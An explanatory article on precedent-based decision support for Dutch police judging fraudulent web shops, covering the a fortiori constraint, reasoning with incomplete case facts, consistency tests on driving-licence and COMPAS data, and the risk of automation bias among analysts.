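# Precedent-based decision support with incomplete case information, and the risk of automation bias

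## What is precedent-based decision support, and why is missing information a problem for it?

Precedent-based decision support is software that advises a person on a new case by comparing it with cases that people have already decided. The software gives reasons for its advice, but the person still makes the decision. The best-documented examples come from Utrecht University and the Dutch police, who built them to deal with online trade fraud, in which web shops or second-hand sellers take a customer's money and send nothing.

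An analyst at the police's national centre for online trade fraud might have to judge a web shop that six customers have complained about. The shop has no trustmark, the seal that a certifying company grants to shops registered with it, and a program that scanned the site found no page with terms and conditions. The site advertises a safe payment method, but nobody has tried it yet. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) works through a case like this one, though the real system tracks more than these four facts. The analyst gets each fact in a different way. The police's own records show the number of complaints, and the trustmark company can confirm who is registered. The terms and conditions are less certain, because the program searches the site's code for particular links and can miss a page that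 exists. To check the payment method, a person has to start a purchase and see whether it works. Other facts take a phone call or a completed payment. For instance, only a payment shows whether the money goes to a foreign bank account, which the Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) lists as a warning sign in its advice to shoppers, *How to spot a fake online shop*.

A wrong judgement does harm in either direction. If the police judge a shop fraudulent, it goes offline. According to SIDN, the organisation that runs the .nl domain, the police report such a shop to its hosting company, to SIDN and often to its payment provider, and also publish a list of active fake shops. An honest trader with a bad courier could lose a business this way. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the police systems, reports that many complaints turn out to concern deliveries that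 failed without any intent to deceive.

If the analyst judges the shop trustworthy, the police can add it to a white list of trusted shops, which they consult when new complaints come in. One of the thesis's sample messages advises a citizen against filing a complaint, since the purchase was from a trusted shop. If a fraudulent shop is on the white list by mistake, its later victims could get the same message.

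### Deciding by rule and deciding by comparison

The fraud centre has two tasks. The first is to take in complaints and find out whether the person complaining has been the victim of a crime. The second is to judge web shops. When the police launched an online aid for the first task in 2019, Gijs van der Linden of the fraud centre put the number of complaints at 42,000 a year. He said in Security Management's *hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting* that in about 10,000 of them, an officer who studied the file found no criminal offence.

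Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. At intake, the analyst asks whether that rule applies and whether an exception defeats it. Odekerken gives the example of John, who receives a tracking code for a bicycle, then pays for it, but has not received it after three days. This looks like fraud until an officer points out that the postal company is on strike, so the bicycle may still arrive. The police's intake tool imitates this rule-based reasoning.

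Because no legal rule defines when a web shop is fraudulent, analysts rely on experience, comparing each new shop with shops they have judged before. Each past case, stored with its facts and the outcome a human gave it, is a precedent. The stored collection is the case base, and the new case awaiting a decision is the focus case. Van Woerkom (2025) notes in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* that comparison with earlier cases is also the core of *stare decisis*, the principle in common law systems by which judges and lawyers rely on precedents to justify their conclusions.

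This example, also from the thesis, shows how such a comparison works. Yesterday an analyst judged shop X fraudulent. It had no terms and conditions and some complaints against it, but it offered a safe way to pay. Today's shop Y also has no terms and conditions, offers no safe way to pay and has drawn many complaints. Y is as bad as X or worse on every point, so an analyst who judged X fraudulent must judge Y fraudulent too. The next section explains this principle, the a fortiori constraint, in full. The principle appeals to the police because it makes decisions consistent. Odekerken and colleagues want the same decision to follow in every similar or more extreme situation. However, the comparison doesn't test whether the judgement of X was right, so a mistake about X would carry over to Y.

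The idea can also be applied outside fraud. In *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tried it for the medical experts who decide whether an applicant for a Dutch driving licence is fit to drive.

### Why facts are missing, and why that matters

Both police tasks begin with incomplete information. People who file a complaint describe what happened in their own words and often do not know which facts matter in law. Odekerken made up a typical complaint in which the writer found a PlayStation on eBay, agreed to have the seller post it because they lived far apart, and has now waited two weeks for it. The writer does not say whether they paid, which matters because someone who paid nothing has not been defrauded. Before the intake tool existed, an analyst often had to contact the complainant and ask.

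Web shops are hard to assess partly because scanning programs make mistakes, some facts are invisible from the outside, and fraudsters adapt. SIDN once had a detection tool that relied, among other signs, on long page titles listing various luxury goods. The long titles began to disappear as soon as the makers of fake shops realised that the tool was detecting their sites, a SIDN engineer recalled in DutchNews.nl's *Detection tool helped spot 4,300 fake dot.nl webshops last year* (2020). A sign that a program can detect one year may be gone the next, and a person then has to look for another.

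If the software filled in missing information with the likelier value, it would give the analyst a firm answer based on a guess, and the analyst might never learn this. The shop described earlier has six complaints, no trustmark, no terms and conditions that anyone has found, and an untested payment option. Suppose an analyst previously judged another shop fraudulent that had five complaints, no trustmark, no terms and conditions, and a fake payment option. If the new shop's payment option is also fake, the new shop is at least as bad on every point, so the precedent is enough to judge it fraudulent. If the payment option works, the new shop is better in one respect, and the precedent no longer determines the outcome. The advice therefore depends on a fact that nobody has checked.

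Checking everything is the safer option, but the police do not have time for it. Each phone call and test payment takes an analyst's time, and a fraudulent shop can keep taking orders in the meantime. According to Ekhart's (2022) Utrecht master's thesis, *Taking down malicious webshops*, the fraud centre could not keep up with the number of reports.

Much of the checking would also be wasted. In the example that Odekerken and colleagues use, the case base holds another fraudulent shop that had terms and conditions but also had a fake payment option, no trustmark and only two complaints. Once a test shows that the new shop's payment option is fake, the analyst doesn't need to look for a terms page that the program may have missed, because the shop counts as fraudulent with or without one. The analyst therefore needs to know which of the missing facts could still change the outcome.

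### Transparency and caution

Odekerken requires software that advises the police to be transparent, meaning that the experts who use it can understand its advice and correct its mistakes. When analysts conclude that a shop is fraudulent, they write down the facts behind their conclusion, because the police need those reasons to warn the public and to ask a registrar to take the site down. A verdict without reasons would be of little use for either purpose. A comparison with precedents can supply these reasons by identifying a particular earlier shop and the facts that make the new one comparable.

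The software must also be able to abstain. If the precedents do not settle a case, it returns "undecided" and the analyst chooses. A wrong decision has serious consequences here, and a system that always had to name an outcome would sometimes do so without good grounds.

A system that meets both requirements still needs a person. The designers ruled out full automation because some complaints and shops need detailed manual investigation. They chose to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes or approves each decision the system advises on. For web shops, Odekerken and Bex (2020), in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, require a human analyst to check every piece of advice.

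Classifiers are more often built with machine learning, which here would mean training a model on many shops or complaints that people have already labelled. Odekerken and Bex give three reasons against this for web shops. First, fraudsters adapt, so an AI expert would have to keep updating the model, and Odekerken and Bex wanted a system that takes in analysts' corrections and new cases directly. Second, the analyst has to stay actively involved, both to catch errors and to find facts that can only be found manually. Third, the police need the kind of explanations that analysts already write.

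For intake, the team tried training machine learning models to predict the right advice from the text of a complaint. Odekerken calls the results unsatisfactory. The models did not account for what the complainant had left out, nobody could explain their advice well, and even with perfect predictions the police would still have had to collect the missing facts. The team also experimented briefly with models that would learn which follow-up questions to ask. Training them required a set of reliably labelled complaints, which did not exist because busy analysts had often not had time to ask all the relevant questions.

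Some of these reasons are more convincing today than others. Retraining a model takes work but is feasible, and Odekerken and Bex admit that writing rules by hand takes significant work too. Designers can also make a statistical classifier abstain when its confidence is low. The intake experiments predate today's large language models, which can ask sensible follow-up questions without any training on police files.

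The case for explanation has held up best. The Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, the Dutch government's public entry on the intake tool, still listed the tool as in use in November 2025. The entry states that the tool can show exactly which legal rules led to a question and why another question is unnecessary. A language model can also produce an explanation, but that explanation is not guaranteed to match how the model arrived at its answer.

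### Automation bias

A human in the loop protects against bad advice only if they actually check it. Odekerken and Bex warned from the start about what the literature calls the control problem, in which an analyst hands too much responsibility to the classifier and fails to notice when it is wrong.

Psychologists study much the same danger as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it leaves out, without checking it sufficiently against other evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. Her *Automation* defines a commission error as following an automated instruction without verifying it against other available information, or even though other sources contradict it. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

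Suppose the system at the fraud centre advises that a shop is trustworthy because it lists a valid VAT number and an existing Chamber of Commerce number, but the file also contains a complaint from a customer whose payment went to a foreign bank account. If the analyst approves the advice anyway and the shop turns out to be fraudulent, the analyst has made a commission error. An omission error could occur if a shop displays a trustmark logo it has no right to use and the scanning program fails to recognise the image as a logo. The analyst sees no warning, never looks at the logo and lets the shop pass.

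People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. An analyst who has seen the system go wrong a few times may dismiss a well-founded warning, and the shop goes on collecting money. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Reducing one can increase the other, since an analyst who learns to distrust the system will also distrust it when it is right.

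Missing information makes over-reliance more likely because the system gives no warning about a fact that nobody has looked up, and advice based on the facts known so far can look as firm as advice based on all of them. Missing information also makes deference hard to detect afterwards. When an analyst agrees with advice that happens to be correct, the record looks the same whether the analyst made the test payment or only clicked "approve".

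## How do past cases settle a new one?

Comparing two web shops is easy when one is at least as bad as the other on every point. More often, each shop is better in some respect, and someone has to weigh the points against each other. The method behind the police system handles only the easy comparisons and leaves the weighing to the analyst. It comes from about forty years of research on how lawyers argue from precedents.

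### From HYPO to the result model

Van Woerkom traces this research to HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built for American trade secret law. Trade secrets are hard to define, so HYPO compared disputes on multi-valued characteristics, called dimensions, such as how widely outsiders knew the information and how much its owner had spent developing it. Given a new dispute, HYPO could cite a precedent for one side, point out how the precedent differed from the dispute, and rebut that objection. It could do the same for the other side.

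Vincent Aleven and Ashley built CATO to teach law students. It reduced the dimensions to factors, which are either present or absent, and arranged the factors in a hierarchy. For example, the fact that nobody outside a business knows a piece of information supports the more abstract point that the information is valuable, which bears on whether it is a trade secret.

HYPO and CATO produced arguments that a judge could accept or reject. The philosopher John Horty asked when a precedent binds a later judge. Under his result model (2004, 2011), once a court has decided that the factors for one side outweigh the factors against it, the court must decide the same way in any later case that has at least the same factors for that side and no further factors against it. Roth had formulated the same principle at about the same time. Horty extended the model from factors to dimensions in 2019, and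 the Utrecht researchers use this version.

The result model left out CATO's factor hierarchy, and van Woerkom's dissertation restores it. *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) answers the criticism that such models do not account for how strongly the lower factors support the abstract ones.

Horty also proposed an alternative, the reason model, which stores each precedent with the reason for the decision. Suppose an analyst judges a shop trustworthy despite many complaints. The shop has a trustmark and a terms page, but the analyst records only the trustmark as the reason. Under the result model, this precedent applies only to shops that have both. Under the reason model, a trustmark is enough, provided nothing counts against the new shop that didn't count against the old one. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners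 through Classifiers* (2022) states the reason model's constraint as a test, under which a new decision is acceptable if adding it leaves the case base free of contradictions.

The reason model draws more from each precedent, but only if someone records the reason correctly. The result model needs only the facts and the outcome, so it is easier to apply to existing records. The two models are closely related. Van Woerkom proved that if you delete from each precedent the factors that favoured the outcome but were not part of the reason, the result model finds a contradiction in exactly the case bases where the reason model does.

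### The a fortiori constraint

A dimension is a characteristic of a case whose possible values are ordered by how strongly they favour one outcome. For the number of complaints, higher values favour CONTRA, which here means fraudulent. The trustmark dimension is 1 if the shop has a trustmark and 0 if it does not, and 1 favours PRO, or trustworthy. The ordering ranks values only within a single dimension, so it does not show how many complaints would outweigh a trustmark.

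A fact situation gives every dimension one value, and a precedent pairs a fact situation with an outcome.

One fact situation is *at least as strong* as another for PRO if its value on every dimension favours PRO at least as much as the other's does. A single less favourable value rules this out, so often neither of two shops is at least as strong as the other.

Under the a fortiori constraint, if a new case is at least as strong for PRO as a PRO precedent in the case base, the new case must be PRO too. The same holds for CONTRA.

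In symbols, Odekerken and colleagues write a dimension as *d* = (*V*, ≤PRO, ≤CONTRA), where *V* is the set of values. The two orderings mirror each other: *v* ≤PRO *v′* exactly when *v′* ≤CONTRA *v*. If *v*(*d*, *c*) stands for the value of dimension *d* in fact situation *c*, then strength for PRO is

*c*₁ ≥PRO *c*₂ if and only if *v*(*d*, *c*₁) ≥PRO *v*(*d*, *c*₂) for every dimension *d*.

A case base *C* forces the outcome PRO on *c* if and only if

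*C* contains some precedent (*c′*, PRO) such that *c* ≥PRO *c′*.

Replacing PRO with CONTRA throughout gives the definitions for the other side. The order ≥PRO can differ from numerical order. For complaints, 3 ≥PRO 10 is true because three complaints favour the shop more than ten do.

The outcome that the precedents force on a fully known case is its justification status. If they force neither outcome, the status is UNDECIDED.

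This differs from looking for the most similar past case. A new shop with 400 complaints is not very similar to a fraudulent shop with two, but if the other facts match, the extra complaints only strengthen the case for fraud. If a new shop matches a fraudulent one on everything except one point in the new shop's favour, the precedent does not settle the new case, however similar the two are.

### Three precedents and two new shops

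The two fraudulent precedents from the earlier example, shops B and C below, belong to a small invented case base that Odekerken and colleagues use. Shop A is the new case. A 1 means that the shop has the feature and a 0 means that it does not, so a 1 under "fake payment option" counts against the shop.

| Precedent | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
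| Shop A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | PRO |
| Shop B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | CONTRA |
| Shop C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | CONTRA |

Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a terms page, a fake payment option and three complaints, written (1, 1, 1, 3). It matches shop A on the first three dimensions and has fewer complaints, so it is at least as strong for PRO. An analyst judged A trustworthy, so the new shop must be trustworthy too.

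If the earlier shop with six complaints and no trustmark also has no terms page but has a working payment option, its facts are (0, 0, 0, 6). Because the payment option works, shops B and C are not grounds for calling it fraudulent. Shop A is not grounds for calling it trustworthy either, because A had a trustmark and a terms page, so the shop's status is UNDECIDED.

Shop B turns out to be redundant. It has no terms page and more complaints than C, and otherwise the two are the same, so C already forces the outcome that B received. Any shop that B would settle, C settles too. Van Woerkom calls a precedent whose outcome no other precedent forces a *landmark*. A and C are the landmarks here, and everything this case base can settle follows from them:

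- A shop with a trustmark, a terms page and at most ten complaints is trustworthy, whether or not its payment option is fake.
- A shop with no trustmark, a fake payment option and at least two complaints is fraudulent, whether or not it has a terms page.

All other shops are undecided. That includes a shop with no trustmark, a working payment option and 500 complaints, because no precedent shows that complaints can outweigh a working payment option.

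A lawyer would probably argue that 500 complaints are more than enough. *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, formalises this kind of argument. Someone can cite a precedent that does not force the outcome, as long as the points on which the new case is stronger compensate for those on which it is weaker. But then somebody has to specify what compensates for what, and the result model gets its certainty from avoiding that step.

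More precedents would leave fewer shops undecided, but they cannot always settle every possible case. In earlier work with Grossi, Prakken and Verheij, van Woerkom calls a case base *complete* if it forces an outcome on every possible fact situation, and proves that some sets of dimensions do not allow this. Their example is the risk that a convict will reoffend, where youth and many earlier offences both point to high risk. No precedent settles the case of somebody who is older than everyone judged high-risk so far and has more offences than everyone judged low-risk so far. However many precedents people add, it is always possible to describe another such person.

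The model also assumes that an increase in any one dimension favours the same outcome regardless of the others. Van Woerkom and his co-authors repeat a counterexample from Prakken and Sartor, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. Web shops could raise a similar problem. Ten complaints are alarming for a shop with a hundred customers but not for one with a million, so a case base that leaves out shop size could force the wrong outcome on a large retailer.

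### When precedents contradict each other

The method relies on consistency, the property that a case base never forces both outcomes on the same case. One wrong entry can make the case base inconsistent. Suppose a shop has a trustmark, a terms page, a working payment option and four complaints, or (1, 1, 0, 4), and an analyst mistakenly records it as fraudulent. This shop is stronger for PRO than shop A, so A forces it to be trustworthy, but it is recorded as fraudulent.

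Every shop with a trustmark, a terms page and between four and ten complaints now gets both outcomes. The basic procedure that Odekerken and colleagues describe checks the precedents one at a time and returns the outcome of the first one that applies, so with a contradictory case base, the advice would depend on the order in which the precedents are stored.

The mistaken entry also affects shops that have little in common with it. It has the most favourable value on three of the four dimensions, so every other shop is at least as strong for CONTRA on those three. The mistake therefore forces the outcome "fraudulent" on any shop with four or more complaints, including the one that was previously undecided. Adding correct precedents later does not undo this. Van Woerkom shows that the result model is *monotonic*, so a new precedent can force additional outcomes but can never cancel one that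 an existing precedent forces.

Odekerken and colleagues accept that consistency is a strong assumption in general, but consider it reasonable for decision support because the users control the case base. An analyst who disagrees with the precedents has to repair the conflict before storing the new decision.

Courts cannot edit their past decisions like this. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) keeps the conflicting precedents and resolves the conflict by the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. Police analysts have no hierarchy of courts, but dates might help them, since fraudsters change their methods and recent judgements may be a better guide. But preferring the newest precedent does not protect against recent mistakes, and in the example above it would favour the mistaken entry over shop A.

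Van Woerkom and his co-authors measure how common contradictions are in a large set of records using a consistency percentage, the share of cases on which no other case forces the opposite outcome. Researchers can use it to test how well the model fits decisions that people made without it.

### A test on driving licences

Nouwens and colleagues ran such a test at the Dutch Central Office of Driving Certification. Clear rules settle many applications there, and medical experts decide the rest. The office was reluctant to use machine learning because of government policy on transparency, and wanted to know whether comparing applications with past cases could help the experts.

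After removing records with obvious errors, the researchers had 30,584 cases covering matters such as eyesight, diabetes and heart disease. Experts often leave a field empty when there is no health problem, so the researchers filled empty fields with the value most favourable to the applicant when comparing strength. They derived the ordering of each dimension from statistical correlations, and an expert at the office corrected the orderings that looked wrong. Free text has no natural ordering, so they could not apply the a fortiori constraint to 14,741 cases. The other 15,843 cases had 123 dimensions in total.

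Nouwens and colleagues used 80% of the cases as precedents and the rest as a test. After they set aside 16 cases, 7,630 test cases remained, of which the experts had judged 3,730 fit to drive and 3,900 unfit. They compared four models. One copied the decision from the most similar past case, without applying the a fortiori constraint. The other three followed the precedents whenever these forced exactly one outcome, and differed in how they handled the other cases.

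| Model | If precedents do not force exactly one outcome | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | (does not use the constraint) | 91.8% |
| Combined | copy the most similar case | 91.2% |
| Default to fit | answer "fit to drive" | 69.6% |
| Default to unfit | answer "unfit to drive" | 63.9% |

The precedents forced exactly one outcome in 2,926 of the test cases (38%) and gave no usable answer in the other 4,704. Free text prevented an answer in 2,657 of those, and the precedents forced either both outcomes or neither in the remaining 2,047.

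This explains why the default models did so badly. The model that defaulted to "fit" passed 2,186 people whom the experts had judged unfit, and the one that defaulted to "unfit" rejected 2,702 people whom the experts had passed. A default is a guess, and the models used it in most cases. A system that can answer "undecided" avoids those errors, but it would have given the experts no advice on more than six in ten of these cases.

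The constraint did better where it gave an answer. The counts that Nouwens and colleagues published imply that the forced outcome matched the experts' decision in 2,742 of the 2,926 cases, or about 94%. But similarity did slightly better still on those cases. The researchers' abstract calls the combined model the most accurate, but in their results it got 43 fewer cases right than similarity alone. The two models differ only where precedents force an outcome, so, leaving aside ties between equally similar cases, the constraint must have caused the shortfall, although the researchers had expected it to help.

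Many of the errors were traced to contradictions between precedents. Of the 15,843 cases the model could compare, only 54.5% were consistent. Experts at the office also traced some errors to a wrongly ordered dimension.

Nouwens and colleagues conclude that full automation is infeasible but that a tool with a human in the loop might be feasible. They also argue that agreement with past decisions is evidence of a good model only if the system has the same knowledge as the experts and reasons with it in the same way, and if different experts make the same decisions. Their own consistency figure casts doubt on the last condition. Staff at the office told them informally that they valued being alerted to inconsistent decisions, but the similarity model cannot do this because it has no information about which values favour which outcome. Nouwens and colleagues state in their conference slides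 that they did not test the tool's usefulness.

### What low consistency means

Van Woerkom's tests on other data show how a few unusual cases can produce a figure like this, so we can't conclude from the 45% figure that the driving experts got 45% of their cases wrong.

Van Woerkom and his co-authors examined records of 5,873 people arrested in Florida, including whether each reoffended within two years. The records come from a well-known controversy over COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Only 8% of the cases were consistent. Much of the inconsistency came from a small number of landmarks, including a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend and a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did. Each forced an outcome for more than 4,000 other people, and that outcome was often wrong.

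People who reoffend are not following precedent, so a poor fit is no surprise. The researchers then kept only age and number of earlier offences, and replaced the real outcomes with labels from a simple rule. For example, anyone with more than three earlier offences was labelled likely to reoffend. Consistency rose to 100%. The a fortiori constraint can therefore fit decisions very well if the decision-maker applies a stable standard and each dimension always affects the outcome in the same direction.

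Consistency also depends on which facts are on record. In his 2025 dissertation, van Woerkom tested the risk scores that COMPAS had assigned. The developer says these scores come from regression models, which essentially add up weighted facts. Van Woerkom proved that scores from such a model are always fully consistent, but he found 0% consistency for all three raw risk scores he examined. He thinks the most likely explanation is that COMPAS used information missing from the published data, such as a score for drug problems. Two people who look alike in the data may therefore have received different scores for a good reason that the data doesn't show.

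The same could happen with doctors or fraud analysts. If an analyst judges a shop partly on something the system has no dimension for, such as the tone of its emails to customers, sound decisions will look contradictory. This may explain part of the inconsistency in the driving-licence records, and the way the researchers ordered the dimensions may also contribute. On one set of invented customer data, van Woerkom and his co-authors raised consistency by as much as 36.4% by replacing correlations, the method Nouwens and colleagues started from, with another statistical technique.

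### Forced by precedent, but wrong

Low consistency is a warning that something needs attention. Highly consistent decisions can still be wrong, because the test compares precedents only with each other. For example, an office that wrongly rejected every applicant with diabetes would have a perfectly consistent record on that point.

In the web shop example, an analyst judged shop A trustworthy even though it had a fake payment option and ten complaints. If that judgment was a mistake, nothing in the case base reveals it, because the three precedents do not contradict each other. Shop A still forces the outcome "trustworthy" on every shop with a trustmark, a terms page and no more than ten complaints, even when the analyst has found that the payment option is fake.

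If analysts follow this advice and store the results, the case base fills with trustworthy shops that resemble A. Each was labelled trustworthy only because A was, so they are not independent support for the original judgement, though they look like it. None of them extends or corrects what A already forces. The advice for such a shop changes only when the eleventh complaint arrives, and then only to "undecided". If the police have meanwhile put the shop on their white list and advise its customers not to file complaints, the eleventh may never be recorded.

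## What can the system conclude when some facts are unknown?

The a fortiori constraint compares two cases on every dimension, so it needs a value for each one. The web shop with six complaints is missing at least one value, because its payment option is untested. In the 1980s, HYPO's designers suggested varying the facts of a dispute to see what would change, because a lawyer preparing for trial cannot be certain of every fact. Odekerken and colleagues note that this idea attracted less attention than the rest of HYPO, and that existing work on the result model assumed cases were fully investigated.

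### Sets of possible values

They give each dimension a set of possible values and call a case described this way an *incomplete fact situation*. The set contains only one value if the analyst is certain of it, and every value the dimension can take if nobody has checked.

A fact can also be partly known. In one version of the web shop example, Odekerken gives the payment dimension three values: the shop offers a safe payment method that works, it offers none, or it advertises one that does not work. A program can detect that the site advertises a safe method but cannot determine whether the method works, so it rules out "offers none" and leaves the other two in the set of possible values.

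A *completion* is one way of filling in all the unknown facts, taking one value from each set. If *V*ₚ(*d*, *c*) is the set of possible values for dimension *d* in the incomplete fact situation *c*, then a completion of *c* is a fact situation *c′* such that

*v*(*d*, *c′*) ∈ *V*ₚ(*d*, *c*) for every dimension *d*.

A completion has exactly one value per dimension, so the precedents give it a justification status in the usual way. The incomplete case then has one of four stability statuses:

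- **Stable-PRO** if every completion is PRO.
- **Stable-CONTRA** if every completion is CONTRA.
- **Stable-UNDECIDED** if every completion is UNDECIDED.
- **Unstable** if the completions do not all have the same status.

### Two shops with missing facts

Suppose a shop has a trustmark, a terms page and four complaints, but nobody has tested its payment option. It has two completions, (1, 1, 0, 4) if the option works and (1, 1, 1, 4) if it is fake. An analyst judged the precedent shop A, (1, 1, 1, 10), trustworthy although it had a fake payment option and ten complaints. Both completions are at least as strong for PRO as A, so the new shop is Stable-PRO and a test payment could not change the advice.

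But if the judgement of shop A was a mistake, the Stable-PRO status gives the analyst a reason to skip the test payment that might have exposed it.

Stability depends on the true values staying inside the sets. The shop may have four complaints today, but the number could rise. If the analyst allows for any number from four to ten, the shop is still Stable-PRO. If eleven is also possible, the shop is Unstable, because A had only ten complaints and does not determine the outcome of a case with more.

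The shop with six complaints and no trustmark has two unknown facts, the terms page and the payment option. That makes four completions:

| Terms page | Fake payment option | Completion | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 6) | UNDECIDED | A had a trustmark, and B and C had fake payment options |
| 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0, 6) | UNDECIDED | The same |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 6) | CONTRA | At least as bad as B and C on every dimension |
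| 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1, 6) | CONTRA | At least as bad as C on every dimension |

Two completions are CONTRA and two are UNDECIDED, so the shop is Unstable. None is PRO, so the precedents will not force "trustworthy", whatever the analyst finds out about the terms page or the payment option.

Only the payment option determines which of the remaining statuses the shop gets. The shop becomes Stable-CONTRA if a test shows that the option is fake, and Stable-UNDECIDED if the payment works. Once the payment has worked, finding a terms page would not help, because the precedents do not settle the case with or without one, and the analyst has to decide.

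In their first version of the method, Odekerken and colleagues kept both a current value and a set of possible values for a dimension. Suppose a program has found a terms page on a shop with a trustmark, a working payment option and four complaints, but the program sometimes mistakes another page for a terms page. The current value for the terms page is 1, and the possible values are 0 and 1. The system would show the analyst the initial advice PRO, based on the current values, and the status Unstable. The later version, described in the thesis, has no current values, and the analyst starts from the stability status. This makes an analyst in a hurry less likely to mistake a provisional answer for a final one.

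### Precedents with missing facts

Analysts also decide cases before they know everything. At first they could not store such a decision with facts missing, because every precedent needed exactly one value per dimension. Suppose the six-complaint shop passes the test payment. It is now Stable-UNDECIDED, and the analyst judges it trustworthy because customers can pay safely. Nobody has found out whether the shop has a terms page, but the answer would not change this judgement.

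The precedents did not settle this shop, so the analyst's judgement is new information. If the analyst left the shop out of the case base, the next analyst with a similar shop would have to start again. Leaving out every such shop would also skew the case base towards shops that analysts had reason to investigate thoroughly.

Searching for the terms page would take time, and the analyst thinks the result would not matter. If the analyst instead guesses that the page exists, the stored precedent is (0, 1, 0, 6), which cannot decide a later case about a shop without a terms page, even though the analyst thought the page irrelevant. If the analyst guesses that there is no page, the precedent covers shops with and without one. But the record then contains a fact that nobody established, and the system may later cite it to explain its advice.

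In *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases*, Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023) let the analyst store the set {0, 1} for the terms page, together with the outcome. The outcome then applies to every completion, so in the example the analyst declares the shop trustworthy whether or not it has a terms page. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) combines such precedents with incomplete focus cases in a single method.

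The a fortiori constraint changes accordingly. A case base *C* forces outcome *o* on a fully known case *c* if and only if

*C* contains some incomplete case (*c′*, *o*) with at least one completion *c″* such that *c* ≥ₒ *c″*.

One matching completion is enough because the analyst has given the outcome to all of them. Each completion works as a precedent of its own, and a new case needs only one precedent to settle it.

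In practice, the completion least favourable to the outcome decides the most later cases, because it is the easiest for a later case to match. For the shop that passed the payment test, this completion is (0, 0, 0, 6). Under the stored judgement, every shop with a working payment option and at most six complaints therefore counts as trustworthy, whatever its trustmark or terms page.

Van Woerkom reaches the same result in a different way. He leaves unknown factors undefined and proves that a precedent with undefined factors constrains later cases as if each of those factors had the value less favourable to the outcome. He treats a new case with unknown factors in the same way, so precedents force an outcome only if they would still force it when every unknown factor was unfavourable to that outcome.

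So far, a single complete precedent with the least favourable values would have had the same effect, though its record would have been partly invented. But there is not always a least favourable value. Odekerken also describes a complaints dimension that takes retractions into account. On this dimension, a shop with few complaints, none of them retracted, is neither better nor worse than a shop with many complaints, some of them retracted. If a precedent could have either of these values, neither completion is less favourable, so no single completion can stand in for both.

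### When time runs out

Odekerken and colleagues call this rule convenient when the user is certain of an outcome regardless of the remaining uncertainties. But the procedure in the thesis also lets the analyst stop investigating and decide the case once further work no longer seems worthwhile given the available resources. An analyst who stops for that reason may not be certain of the outcome, yet the stored case looks the same as one decided with certainty.

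Suppose the analyst has no time to test the six-complaint shop's payment option but suspects that it is fake. The analyst stores the shop as fraudulent, with the terms page and the payment option both unknown, which the method allows. The completion least favourable to CONTRA is (0, 1, 0, 6), so the system now treats every shop with no trustmark and at least six complaints as fraudulent, even one with a terms page and a payment option that an analyst has tested and found to work. The first analyst never made that judgement, because they suspected that the payment option was fake.

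If the analyst had tested the payment option and found it fake, storing the shop as fraudulent would have changed nothing, because shop C already forces that outcome. Storing it without the test created a far-reaching precedent that removes the reason to test similar shops in future. A later shop with no trustmark and seven complaints is now Stable-CONTRA before anyone has looked at its payment option.

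The less an analyst knows about a shop when making a decision about it, the more future cases that decision can settle. This makes sense if the analyst left a fact open because it was irrelevant, but not if the analyst ran out of time.

A narrower rule would avoid the problem by letting a decision settle only later cases that are at least as strong for the outcome as *every* completion. The real shop matches one of the completions, but the analyst does not know which, so only those cases are certain to be at least as strong as the real shop. The hurried decision would then settle only shops with no trustmark, no terms page, a fake payment option and at least six complaints. Shop C already settles all of those, so the decision would add nothing. However, if an analyst had deliberately judged that a missing fact does not matter, the narrower rule would also discard part of that judgement.

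The system could let analysts choose between the two rules, but they would have to say why a fact is missing. The reason model is another option, since it stores the reason for each decision. If the system asked an analyst to confirm that "no trustmark and six complaints" is reason enough to call a shop fraudulent, the analyst could see how much the precedent would cover, and refuse. Odekerken and colleagues think that incomplete precedents and the reason model are strongly related, but they left the connection for future work.

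The police use a simplified version of the method, so the example shows a risk in the definitions but is not evidence of what happens at the fraud centre.

### Keeping incomplete precedents consistent

When all the facts of a case are known, an analyst can keep the case base consistent by storing the case as PRO only if the precedents don't force CONTRA. This check doesn't work for an incomplete case, because its completions can have different statuses. Odekerken and colleagues therefore introduce *possibility*. A case is Possible-PRO if at least one completion is PRO, and they define Possible-CONTRA and Possible-UNDECIDED in the same way. A case can have more than one of these properties. For example, before the payment test, the six-complaint shop is both Possible-CONTRA and Possible-UNDECIDED.

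If the case base is consistent to begin with, an analyst can store an incomplete case as PRO without creating a contradiction if and only if the case is not Possible-CONTRA. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the case is Possible-CONTRA. Then the existing precedents force CONTRA on one of its completions. Storing the case as PRO would force PRO on the same completion, so the case base would force both outcomes on it.
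2. Suppose instead that storing the case as PRO creates a contradiction. The case base was consistent before, so the new entry must conflict with an existing CONTRA precedent. This means that some completion of the new case is at least as strong for CONTRA as some completion of that precedent. The precedent therefore already forced CONTRA on it, and the case was Possible-CONTRA.

The same argument with the sides swapped shows that an analyst can store a case as CONTRA only if it is not Possible-PRO. UNDECIDED completions do not prevent this, because the precedents do not decide them for either side.

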